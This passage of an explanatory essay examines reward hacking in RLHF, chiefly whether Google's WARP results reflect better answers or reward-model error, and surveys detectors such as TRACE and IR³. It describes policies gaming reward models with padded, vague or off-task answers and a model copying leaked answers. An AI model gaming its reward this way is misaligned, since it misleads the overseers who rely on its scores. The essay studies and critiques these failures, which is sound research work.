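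**A better reward model should be harder to hack.** The evidence supports this. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' formulas, and WARM's averaged reward models delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. WARP also loosens the restraint on drift, which may offset some of the extra protection that a better reward model provides. Without a control or an oracle, nobody can tell how much of that protection remains.

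**The researchers wanted a good model as well as a good experiment.** They compared WARP's policies with released models from Google and Mistral, and BOND was used directly in products. Training on a weak reward model to keep the strong one as a check would have made the policies worse. The WARM researchers accepted worse policies, though they could have trained on the more accurate PaLM-XS model if they had only wanted the best summaries.

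This is a good reason for Google to train the models it releases this way, but a less convincing reason to have no oracle experiment at all. The researchers could have run a second, smaller test of the method, training on a weak proxy and using the large reward model as a check. The five rounds of WARP took 66,000 training steps across ten runs, and a single pair of 9,000-step runs would have added about a quarter to that. However, a result obtained with a weak proxy may not hold for a strong one, and WARM had already found that changing the labelling method altered how its reward models behaved.

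**A weaker checker may be wrong when it disagrees.** Suppose the proxy orders a fraction $a$ of pairs correctly, the checker a fraction $b$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a pair, the checker is right with probability

$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a) + a(1-b)}$$

Suppose the proxy is 80% accurate, the checker is 76% accurate, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a pair of answers, the checker is right 44% of the time, so the proxy is the better guide. If the accuracies are swapped, which is roughly the situation in WARM, the checker is right in 56% of disagreements. Even a more accurate checker is therefore not much help on a single pair, and researchers have to look at averages over many answers.

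These figures are for ordinary answers. Training steers the policy towards answers that the proxy overrates, so the proxy becomes less accurate on the answers that need checking. If its accuracy there falls to 60% while the checker's falls only to 70%, the checker is right in 61% of disagreements, although it started out as the weaker model. The checker may do worse if it was trained on the same comparisons and shares the proxy's mistakes, but training the policy doesn't select for mistakes that only the checker makes. A smaller reward model can therefore be a useful check on the largest one, even if it is weaker overall.

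**A larger reward model may not exist, or may cost too much.** Building one would be the main expense, particularly if there is no bigger pretrained language model to start from. Running it as a check would take fairly little compute. In a 9,000-step run with 128 answers per step, the proxy scores about 1.15 million answers. If the larger model scored 2,000 answers every 100 steps, it would score 180,000 in total, or 16% as many.

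Ramé and colleagues describe WARP's reward model as the largest available without giving its size, so it is unclear whether Google had a bigger language model that could have served as the oracle. But a language model can act as a judge without being trained as a reward model. In the WARM experiments, PaLM-L compared summaries using only written instructions, and the Gemma developers also used a large model to compare answers. A similar judge would have been available for WARP, though it would have been less independent if the reward model had been built from the same language model.

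## Can reward hacking be detected without an oracle?

Researchers who have only the proxy's scores can find reasons to suspect reward hacking, but they can't confirm it or rule it out, because that requires comparing the proxy score with the true quality. Other evidence, such as the KL divergence, the length of the answers or an outside judge's verdict, can strengthen or weaken the suspicion.

### Why one score is not enough

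Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If $J_1$ is a policy's average proxy reward and $J_2$ its average true reward, there must be policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

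Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, changing which rooms the robot cleans can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

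The first proxy is safe only while the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose it instead acts at random, cleaning only the attic nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. It earns an average of 0.9 from each reward function. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner's reward function, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two reward functions gives all policies the same value. For a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with a corrected condition.

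Language models sample their words, so almost any reward model that departs from people's preferences is probably hackable in this sense. Not every training run will hack it, though. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The relevant question for an experiment like WARP is whether its own runs raised the reward model's score while making the outputs worse by people's preferences.

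The proxy's scores can't settle this, and sometimes even the answers can't. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of two features of an answer, accuracy and detail. One group of readers values detail half as much as accuracy, and another finds it a nuisance and subtracts half a point for each point of detail. Here is an invented training run:

| KL (nats) | Accuracy | Detail | Proxy score | Quality for readers who like detail | Quality for readers who dislike it |
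|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

If the readers belong to the first group, the policy improves throughout, but if they belong to the second, reward hacking begins after a KL of 15. The scores, the KL and the answers are the same in both cases, so only the readers could say which case applies. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons helps a little, but those comparisons cover ordinary answers, which vary little in detail and on which the two groups mostly agree.

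Applying a looser definition also requires knowing the true reward. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. If the run above ended at its optimum, it would not count even for the second group, because 0.25 is still above zero.

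### WARP's run without a KL penalty

To compare with their moving anchor, Ramé and colleagues also trained WARP policies with the usual penalty on drift from the SFT policy, at several strengths. The reward levelled off at about −0.62 with $\beta = 0.1$ and at about −0.46 with $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), the reward rose very quickly, and the KL hit the cut-off of 200 after about 1,000 of the planned 9,000 steps. They write that this gain came "largely through hacking", and cite the exploding KL as evidence.

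This inference is reasonable, since quality eventually fell in the oracle experiments as policies drifted. But "largely" is a claim about proportion, and checking it would require comparing the gain in reward with the gain in quality, and nobody measured quality.

Some changes raise the KL without affecting quality. If the SFT policy opens one answer in a million with a particular greeting, always using that greeting adds 13.8 nats of KL but makes the answers hardly better or worse. Some of the unpenalised run's drift may have been harmless in this way. The moving anchor gave a better KL–reward front than the fixed-anchor runs, which suggests that part of the unpenalised run's drift didn't even raise the proxy score.

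In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on maths problems with the correct answer hidden in the prompt, and another on the same problems without it. They knew which model was hacking because the first had learned to copy the answers. KL rose similarly in both models, so it did not indicate which one was hacking.

### Reward hacking at low KL

A low KL is no guarantee of safety. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Their result depends on how common very large errors are. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large one falls more slowly than any exponential:

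$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } s > 0$$

Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. If the errors instead make the proxy score heavy-tailed under the SFT policy, while true quality is light-tailed, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the SFT policy, with almost no gain in true quality. Such a policy nearly always answers as the SFT policy would, but very rarely gives an answer that the reward model overrates enormously.

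For example, let the probability of an error above $t$ be $t^{-3}$. A new policy raises the share of answers with errors above $t$ from $q = t^{-3}$ to $\alpha = 10/t$ and otherwise leaves the mixture of answers alone. Errors above $t$ average $1.5t$, so the average score rises by about 15 whatever the threshold. The KL is

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

and it shrinks as the threshold rises:

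| Threshold $t$ | Share of such answers, SFT policy | Share, new policy | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy score | Largest gain from error at this KL if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.20 |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 1, for which the largest gain is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. In the bottom row, 99.9% of the answers are of the same kind as before, so the average quality hardly changes. The whole gain in score is error, but this is a borderline case of reward hacking because quality doesn't fall.

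A policy this extreme would be easy to detect without an oracle. The average score would jump while the median barely changed, and a plot of the individual scores would show a few enormous ones.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, though one test on random strings of words was ambiguous. They also searched for the highest-scoring strings. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it could have missed rarer and worse errors.

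They don't expect ordinary RLHF to converge to one of these policies, because with a KL penalty, both the reward and the KL are more likely to keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed value. Once the score is large, the easiest way to raise it further may be to make the rare errors more extreme and let quality decline. Bounding the reward model's output would prevent the catastrophic case. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails than today's reward models.

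Light-tailed error alone does not make a proxy safe, however. The proof that quality keeps rising under light-tailed error also assumes that the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling answers, so the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

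### A falling win rate

Without an oracle, an outside judge can give an approximate measure of answer quality to compare with the proxy reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used such a judge to measure win rate, and defined robustness as keeping a high win rate while training continues to raise the proxy reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open Google model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their reward model was about 70% accurate. At ten points in each run, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compared the policy's answers to 256 test prompts with the SFT policy's answers, with each pair presented in both orders. With 256 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

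Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), changes the reward before the policy sees it. It subtracts the score of a reference answer from the SFT policy and passes the difference through the sigmoid function:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

This reward can't exceed 1, so once an answer is comfortably ahead of the reference, the policy gains little by raising its score further. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with plain PPO and seven other methods. After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, were:

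| Method | What it changes | Answer length relative to the SFT policy | Win rate against the SFT policy, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Nothing | 2.2× | 0.1% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 1.2× | 60.7% |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 4.1× | 0.0% |
| Reg | Adds a regularisation term to reward-model training | 2.1× | 0.0% |
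| Meanstd | Standardises the reward | 3.5× | 0.0% |
| Clip | Cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the mean | 3.4× | 0.0% |
| Minmax | Rescales the reward by its running minimum and maximum | 1.3× | 67.0% |
| LSC | Takes the log-sigmoid of the reward, relative to a high reference score | 1.7× | 47.6% |
| PAR | Takes the sigmoid of the reward, relative to a reference answer | 1.3× | 70.8% |

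On the test prompts, plain PPO's proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell. Fu and colleagues then trained the three best methods for a second epoch. The win rates of WARM and Minmax declined, while PAR's stayed fairly high and stable. All three had looked sound after one epoch, so a method that shows no reward hacking during a run may only have delayed it past the end.

One proposed stopping rule, which needs no outside judge, is to end training with PAR when the training reward levels off. In the main experiments, the win rate was high at that point, but confirming this required measuring win rates, and the rule may not carry over to other set-ups. When Llama3.1-8B was trained with GRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, PAR's proxy reward kept rising as the win rate fell to about 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, there was no sustained reward hacking to prevent, even without PAR.

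The proxy reward does show outright collapse, but late. In a run with Gemma2-9B and plain PPO, reward hacking began at about step 1,500, according to the judge, but the proxy reward didn't collapse until about step 2,600. Someone watching only the proxy reward would have seen apparent progress for the roughly 1,100 steps in between.

WARP's outside comparisons are harder to interpret. Ramé and colleagues found that the reward improved in all five rounds, but the preference scores against Mixtral, a competing open model, were 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, on a scale where "slightly better" counts as 0.5. The last two rounds may have raised the reward without improving the answers, or they may have improved the answers too little for the comparison to detect.

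### Signs in the answers themselves

**Longer answers.** A large increase in answer length is good reason to check a policy. In the table from Fu and colleagues, all five policies with answers more than twice as long as the SFT policy's had win rates near zero. ODIN, which is designed to remove the reward for length, produced the longest answers of all. But a modest increase may be a real improvement, particularly if the SFT policy's answers were too brief. Every method, including the best ones, lengthened the answers, and PAR's were longer than WARM's.

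Ramé and colleagues report that optimising the reward alone makes a policy's answers less diverse. This also happens with a perfect reward model. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores half a point more than all the others goes from 10% of the policy's output to 94%. For a factual question with one correct answer, users would want this loss of diversity. It therefore shows that optimisation has been strong, but not that the policy has hacked the reward.

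Reading the answers is a more direct check, because it adds a human judgment to the reward model's score. Fu and colleagues found three recurring faults in plain PPO's answers: impressive words strung together without meaning, excessive length, and text that stays on the topic without doing what the user asked. One prompt asked to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The answer praised Caribbean beaches and hotels at length but gave no comparison.

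A few bad samples show that the reward model overrates some answers, but they don't show that the policy got worse, because the SFT policy also makes mistakes. A fair test would mix answers from both policies and hide from the reader which policy produced each one. Even if a reader finds no faults in 50 randomly chosen answers, the true rate of faulty answers could be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level. Readers also miss errors, and Fu and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made incorrect answers more convincing.

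### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods look for hacking without a second reward model. TRACE, the method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, works on models that write out their reasoning before answering. It rests on the idea that a loophole is usually quicker to use than the task is to solve. It has four steps:

1. Cut off the model's reasoning at various points, for example after 10%, 20% and 30% of the text.
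2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and record the average proxy reward.
3. Plot this reward against the share of the reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.
4. Flag the answer if its area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

A model that has copied a leaked answer might earn 0.9 at every cut-off, which gives an area of 0.9. A model that solves the problem might earn 0.1 until it has used 80% of its reasoning and 0.9 after that, which gives an area of 0.26.

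Wang, Joshi and their co-authors tested TRACE on loopholes they had planted themselves. In maths, they hid the correct answer in the prompt as a problem number, or had the checker accept any negative number. In coding, they put the solution in the prompt or rewarded any program containing the word "else". To identify the cheating answers, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or marked the work with a checker that had no loophole. On maths problems with leaked answers, TRACE's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of cheating answers it caught, was close to 1.0. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. On coding problems with leaked solutions, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

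TRACE would be of little use for WARP's conversational policies, because a model doesn't reach a flattering or padded answer early and then conceal it behind unnecessary reasoning. TRACE also fails when a model stops reasoning, as the smallest model did in one of the coding tests.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers what a policy learned to pursue during RLHF. It trains a network to pick out the RLHF policy's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the policy before RLHF. A policy that exactly optimises the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, so the network's scores approximate the reward behind the change. A second network splits these scores into separate features, such as restating the question or adding caveats. The method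 treats features as signs of hacking if they contribute unusually much to the scores of known hacked answers.

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained policies on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then tested detection in three settings. Given one hacked and one ordinary answer, their method scored the hacked one as more suspicious 86–91% of the time, compared with 68–72% for the proxy score and 58–79% for simple rules written for each setting. The rules did best where the fault was excessive length.

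Even a perfect reconstruction would return the proxy reward, which the WARP researchers already had. The information about true quality comes from the roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking that the method needs. To label them, someone must already know what hacking looks like in that setting. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unanticipated kinds of hacking.

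## Does a higher reward at the same KL mean a better policy?

Papers on RLHF methods often claim that a new method improves the Pareto front between reward and KL, which measures drift from the reference policy. To test this, researchers train policies with each method at several strengths of the KL penalty, or save checkpoints during training, and plot each policy's reward against its KL. The new method improves the front if its curve is higher at every KL. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) makes this claim for DAR, which got higher rewards at lower KL than the methods it was compared with on all three datasets.

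The meaning of a higher curve depends on which model supplies the rewards. WARM scored its policies with a control reward model, but WARP used the same reward model for training and scoring. A higher curve in WARP therefore shows that the method is better at raising that reward model's score without much drift. The extra score may come partly from better answers and partly from answers the reward model overrates.

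New prompts don't solve this problem. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO using prompts kept out of training, which guards against policies that have merely memorised good answers to the training prompts. But a reward model that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too. (In that comparison the two curves were so close that the differences looked like noise.)

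### True reward and error

The average proxy score of a policy $\pi$ is its true reward plus the reward model's average error on its answers:

$$r(\pi) = r^*(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

The gap between two policies with the same KL is therefore

$$r(\pi_A) - r(\pi_B) = \big[r^*(\pi_A) - r^*(\pi_B)\big] + \big[e(\pi_A) - e(\pi_B)\big]$$

A KL–reward plot shows only the left-hand side. Here is an invented example of two methods whose policies have the same KL, with all gains measured from the SFT policy:

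| | Gain in true reward | Gain from error | Gain in proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Method B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| A minus B | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

B scores 0.4 points higher than A on the plot, although A's true reward is 0.2 points higher. Both methods improved the SFT policy, so neither training run necessarily involved reward hacking. But a researcher who switches from A to B because of the plot raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. Choosing the method this way is itself reward hacking, and no KL penalty limits it.

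The risk grows with the number of methods compared. Suppose ten methods give policies of equal true quality, and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The proxy will on average overrate the highest-scoring method by about 0.46 points, because that method is the highest of ten. The same applies to ten settings of one method.

The decomposition assumes that true reward is a number, which is debatable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that if people only compare answers, it isn't clear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. Win rates can also mislead, though, because a policy's win rate according to the proxy can differ from its win rate according to people.

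*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a reversal. Three kinds of reward model each picked the best of up to 405 answers, which corresponds to a KL of up to about 5 nats. The standard kind gave its picks higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the standard kind's picks lowest. This is weaker evidence than a reversal between two policies trained on one reward model, because each reward model scored its own picks, and scores from different reward models may not be comparable even after normalisation.

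### When the ranking survives

The ranking is wrong only if the reward model's errors favour the worse policy by more than the gap in true reward. Researchers could reasonably trust the ranking in several situations.

A higher reward at the same KL does mean a better policy if the reward model's errors are small compared with the gap. If the reward model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on each policy's average, a policy that leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ is truly better. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a lead of 0.4 in proxy score means a lead of at least 0.2 in true reward. Errors are likely to be smallest near the SFT policy, so a higher curve is better evidence at low KL than at high KL. But someone with only the proxy doesn't know $\varepsilon$ or how quickly it grows as KL increases.

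Large errors can also leave the ranking correct if they are equal. If the reward model overrates both policies by 0.8 points, the errors cancel. Unequal errors can also preserve the ranking if they grow with quality. A reward model that doubles every real gain would score A at 3.0 and B at 2.6, which is the right order. Such errors are plausible for two runs of one method with different random seeds. They are less plausible for two methods that search for high scores in different ways, which is the comparison researchers usually want to make.

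Otherwise, they need a measure that doesn't share the reward model's errors. If an independent judge also prefers B's answers, B's lead is probably real. But their agreement is weak evidence if the judge and the reward model both overrate, say, long answers.

### A KL penalty that raised only the proxy score

Gao and colleagues found a case in which the higher reward at the same KL was entirely proxy error. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy with KL penalties of different strengths, and scored them with both the proxy and the oracle. At a given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but the oracle scores were the same regardless of the penalty.

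Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The penalised policy settled at a lower KL, with the same oracle score that an unpenalised policy had at that KL. Without the oracle, the penalised policy's higher proxy score would have suggested that the penalty improves the Pareto front. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and oracle, they left it out of all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

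They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), so it doesn't show that KL penalties never improve the true front. But one case is enough to show that a higher proxy curve can occur without any measurable gain in true reward.

WARP instead penalizes drift from a moving average of the policy's own weights. PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, has a similar built-in limit on how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy. They observed that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on drift from the starting policy, but they didn't know why. WARP's moving anchor may therefore be less prone to the problem they found, but nobody has scored WARP's policies with an oracle to check.

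### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

The same KL can have very different effects under different methods, so plotting reward against KL may not give the fair comparison it is meant to. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-N sampling, both to raise the oracle score and to lower it. The KL of best-of-N grows roughly with $\log N$, while the KL of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

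When they plotted the oracle score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in oracle score, but later reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. One reason is that harmless drift adds to KL. Another is that small, well-aimed changes can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL.

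This can reverse a ranking. Take the earlier invented best-of-N curve, with a true gain of $d(1 - 0.25d)$ and a proxy gain of $1.2d$, where $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Call this the efficient method. Now suppose a wasteful method produces answers of exactly the same quality but needs twice the KL, because half its drift goes on harmless changes of wording:

| KL (nats) | Proxy gain, efficient | Proxy gain, wasteful | True gain, efficient | True gain, wasteful |
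|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 3.39 | 2.40 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The efficient method has the higher proxy score at both KLs. Its answers are also better at 4 nats, but at 8 nats the wasteful method's are better, because it has just reached the peak in quality that the efficient method has already passed. A method that improves the reward-KL front may therefore reach reward hacking at a lower KL.

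KL also misses changes that readers would notice. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL did not reflect. They add that KL is hard to estimate from a limited sample of answers, and that a policy trained to keep the estimate low may learn to exploit the estimation error. The policy could then exploit errors in both the reward and the KL estimate, the two axes of the plot.

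Sometimes the horizontal axis shows different quantities for different methods. DAR penalises drift from both the starting policy and the current policy, and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* plots a blend of the two KLs for it. The current policy is never far away, so the blend may well be smaller than the KL from the starting policy alone. The paper also reports win rates. On these, DAR beat its rivals on two datasets and was only competitive on the third, a slightly weaker result than the fronts showed.

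*ODIN* (2024) replaces both axes. Its plots have answer length on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, a score from a language model that compares the policy's answers with those of the SFT policy:

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Reward models and judges both tend to overrate long answers, so comparing policies at equal length cancels this shared error. It doesn't cancel other shared errors, such as overrating confident or heavily formatted answers. On these plots, policies trained with ODIN's own reward model, which separates length from quality, did better than policies trained with an ordinary one. Fu and colleagues' later test, in which ODIN's answers were the longest of all, suggests that this advantage doesn't hold in every set-up.

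### WARP's fronts

WARP trains two copies of a policy with a moving anchor, merges them by spherical interpolation, and then moves the merged policy part of the way back towards its starting point. Ramé and colleagues produced a front from the last step by varying the fraction $\eta$ of the change that they kept, from 0 (the starting point) to 1 (the merged policy), and plotting the policy's reward and KL at each value.

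These curves were consistently above the paths of the individual training runs. Merging more policies, up to five, raised the curves further. The shaded bands on the plot show how much the results varied over five experiments. Longer training also helped, even at low KL, as long as $\eta$ was smaller. Each repeat of the whole procedure improved the front, but by less each time.

Not every comparison had a clear winner. When Ramé and colleagues began the second round with $\eta = 0.5$ instead of the usual 0.3, the resulting front was better at high KL but worse below a KL of about 65. The choice between the two settings therefore depends on how much drift the developers will accept.

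They also give a theoretical argument for the last step. Under their linear approximation, keeping, for example, 30% of the change from the starting point to the merged policy keeps at most 30% of the KL. If it also keeps at least 30% of the gain in reward, the front must lie on or above a straight line between the two policies. They assume this condition on reward and support it with a plot of rewards from the same reward model that trained the policies. The argument therefore applies to true reward only if true reward behaves the same way, which nobody measured.

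It isn't clear whether merging makes the error larger or smaller. The two copies see the prompts in different orders, so each may learn some tricks that the other doesn't. Merging might dilute those, much as WARM's averaging dilutes the quirks of single reward models, but tricks that both copies learn from their shared reward model would survive. In WARP's favour, Ramé and colleagues fixed the strength of the penalty and the speed of the moving anchor at the start of the project and never changed them, so they didn't choose those settings by searching for the highest score.

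Answer length is direct evidence that the errors were not equal across rounds. At the same KL, third-round policies wrote longer answers than first-round ones, which Ramé and colleagues treat as a form of reward hacking. Some of the third round's lead in reward may therefore come from longer answers.

The WARP paper reports an experiment that subtracted 0.0005 times the answer's length from the reward, which made answers much shorter. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it reduced the length bias and improved the KL-reward front. So length is not the only source of WARP's extra reward, though some of the rest could still come from other reward model errors.

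### WARP's outside comparisons

The best evidence that WARP's gains are real comes from side-by-side comparisons with three models from Mistral, a French AI company. "Slightly better", "better" and "much better" count as 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with minus signs for worse answers and 0 for ties. Ramé and colleagues report these average scores:

| Policy | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
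|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Reinforcement learning with the moving anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

WARP scored higher than the reinforcement-learning baseline against all three opponents, so its higher reward probably reflects better answers. The reward kept rising in rounds 4 and 5, but the side-by-side scores did not, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge.

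The paper doesn't give the number of prompts. Suppose there were 1,000, about as many as in the Gemma report's comparison with Mistral 7B, and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error on the difference between two policies would then be about 0.036 if their scores were independent. Round 3's lead of 0.11 over the baseline, measured against Mixtral, would be about three standard errors, while the differences among rounds 3, 4 and 5 could easily be due to chance.

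The paper doesn't specify whether people or a language model made these judgements, and its citations are consistent with either. It follows the Gemma report in using held-out prompts, and in that report people compared the answers. For the preference rates, it cites the report on Gemini 1.5, another Google model, and a paper on using language models as judges. Who judged matters because of the longer answers. A language-model judge that favours length would share an error with the reward model, so its agreement would be weaker evidence. Human raters can have the same bias, but they are at least independent of the reward model's other faults.

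The comparisons also don't show which part of WARP helped. The baseline already uses the moving anchor, so they test the combined effect of merging, the step back and repetition, but not the effect of the anchor. WARP also had more training. By the end of round 3 it had used 46,000 steps across six runs, compared with a default of 9,000 for a single run. The scores show that WARP's policies were better, but without KLs they can't show whether this held at the same KL.

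The benchmarks are harder to exploit, because most of the questions have answers that are simply right or wrong. Ramé and colleagues tested WARP's round 3 policy on six of them:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Coding | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 55.6 | 66.8 |
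| MATH | Competition maths | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 |

WARP did better than Gemma 1.1 on all six, so its high reward did not come with weaker abilities in these areas. But Gemma 1.1 is a released model that Google trained with BOND, and the table includes neither the reinforcement-learning baseline nor the SFT policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced the same gains, or the SFT policy might already have been better at maths than Gemma 1.1. Gemma 1.1 and the baseline had nearly identical side-by-side scores, so they may be of similar quality, but two models that chat equally well can differ a lot at maths. Scores for the baseline and the SFT policy on the same six tests would have shown whether either explanation was right.

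### The best possible front for one reward model

According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier work proved that the gain in reward grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which limits how high a front can go. If the vertical axis is win rate against the SFT policy instead of reward, the exact optimum is known, and best-of-N nearly reaches it.

Gui and colleagues derive this from the percentiles used earlier. An answer at percentile $u$ of the SFT policy's answers beats a random one with probability $u$, so a policy's win rate is the average of $u$ over its answers. For best-of-N, that is

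$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

at a KL of $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL multiplies the SFT policy's probabilities by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ sets the KL. Best-of-N uses $Nu^{N-1}$ instead, which turns out to be almost as good. At N = 2 its win rate is 66.7%, against 67.6% for the optimal policy with the same KL, and this is the largest difference. At N = 16 both are about 94.1%.

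This makes best-of-N essentially Pareto-optimal, but only for the reward that ranks the answers, which Gui and colleagues assume is the true reward. If a proxy ranks them, the win rate of $N/(N+1)$ is measured by the proxy's own scores, and it is the same however bad the proxy is. A reward model that scored answers at random would give best-of-16 a win rate of 94.1% by its own scores, while readers would prefer its picks only half the time.

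A less extreme example is a proxy that ranks 99% of answers in the right order but puts the worst 1% at the very top. The true win rate of best-of-N is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1} + 0.99^N - 0.99$$

| N | KL (nats) | Win rate according to the proxy | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| 9 | 1.31 | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 36.6% |
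| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 0.9% |

In every row, the policy's proxy score is close to the highest possible at that KL. But the policy actually gets worse after N = 9, and at N = 1,000 it almost always gives one of the worst answers available. This happens even though the proxy orders 98% of random pairs correctly, far more than real reward models do.

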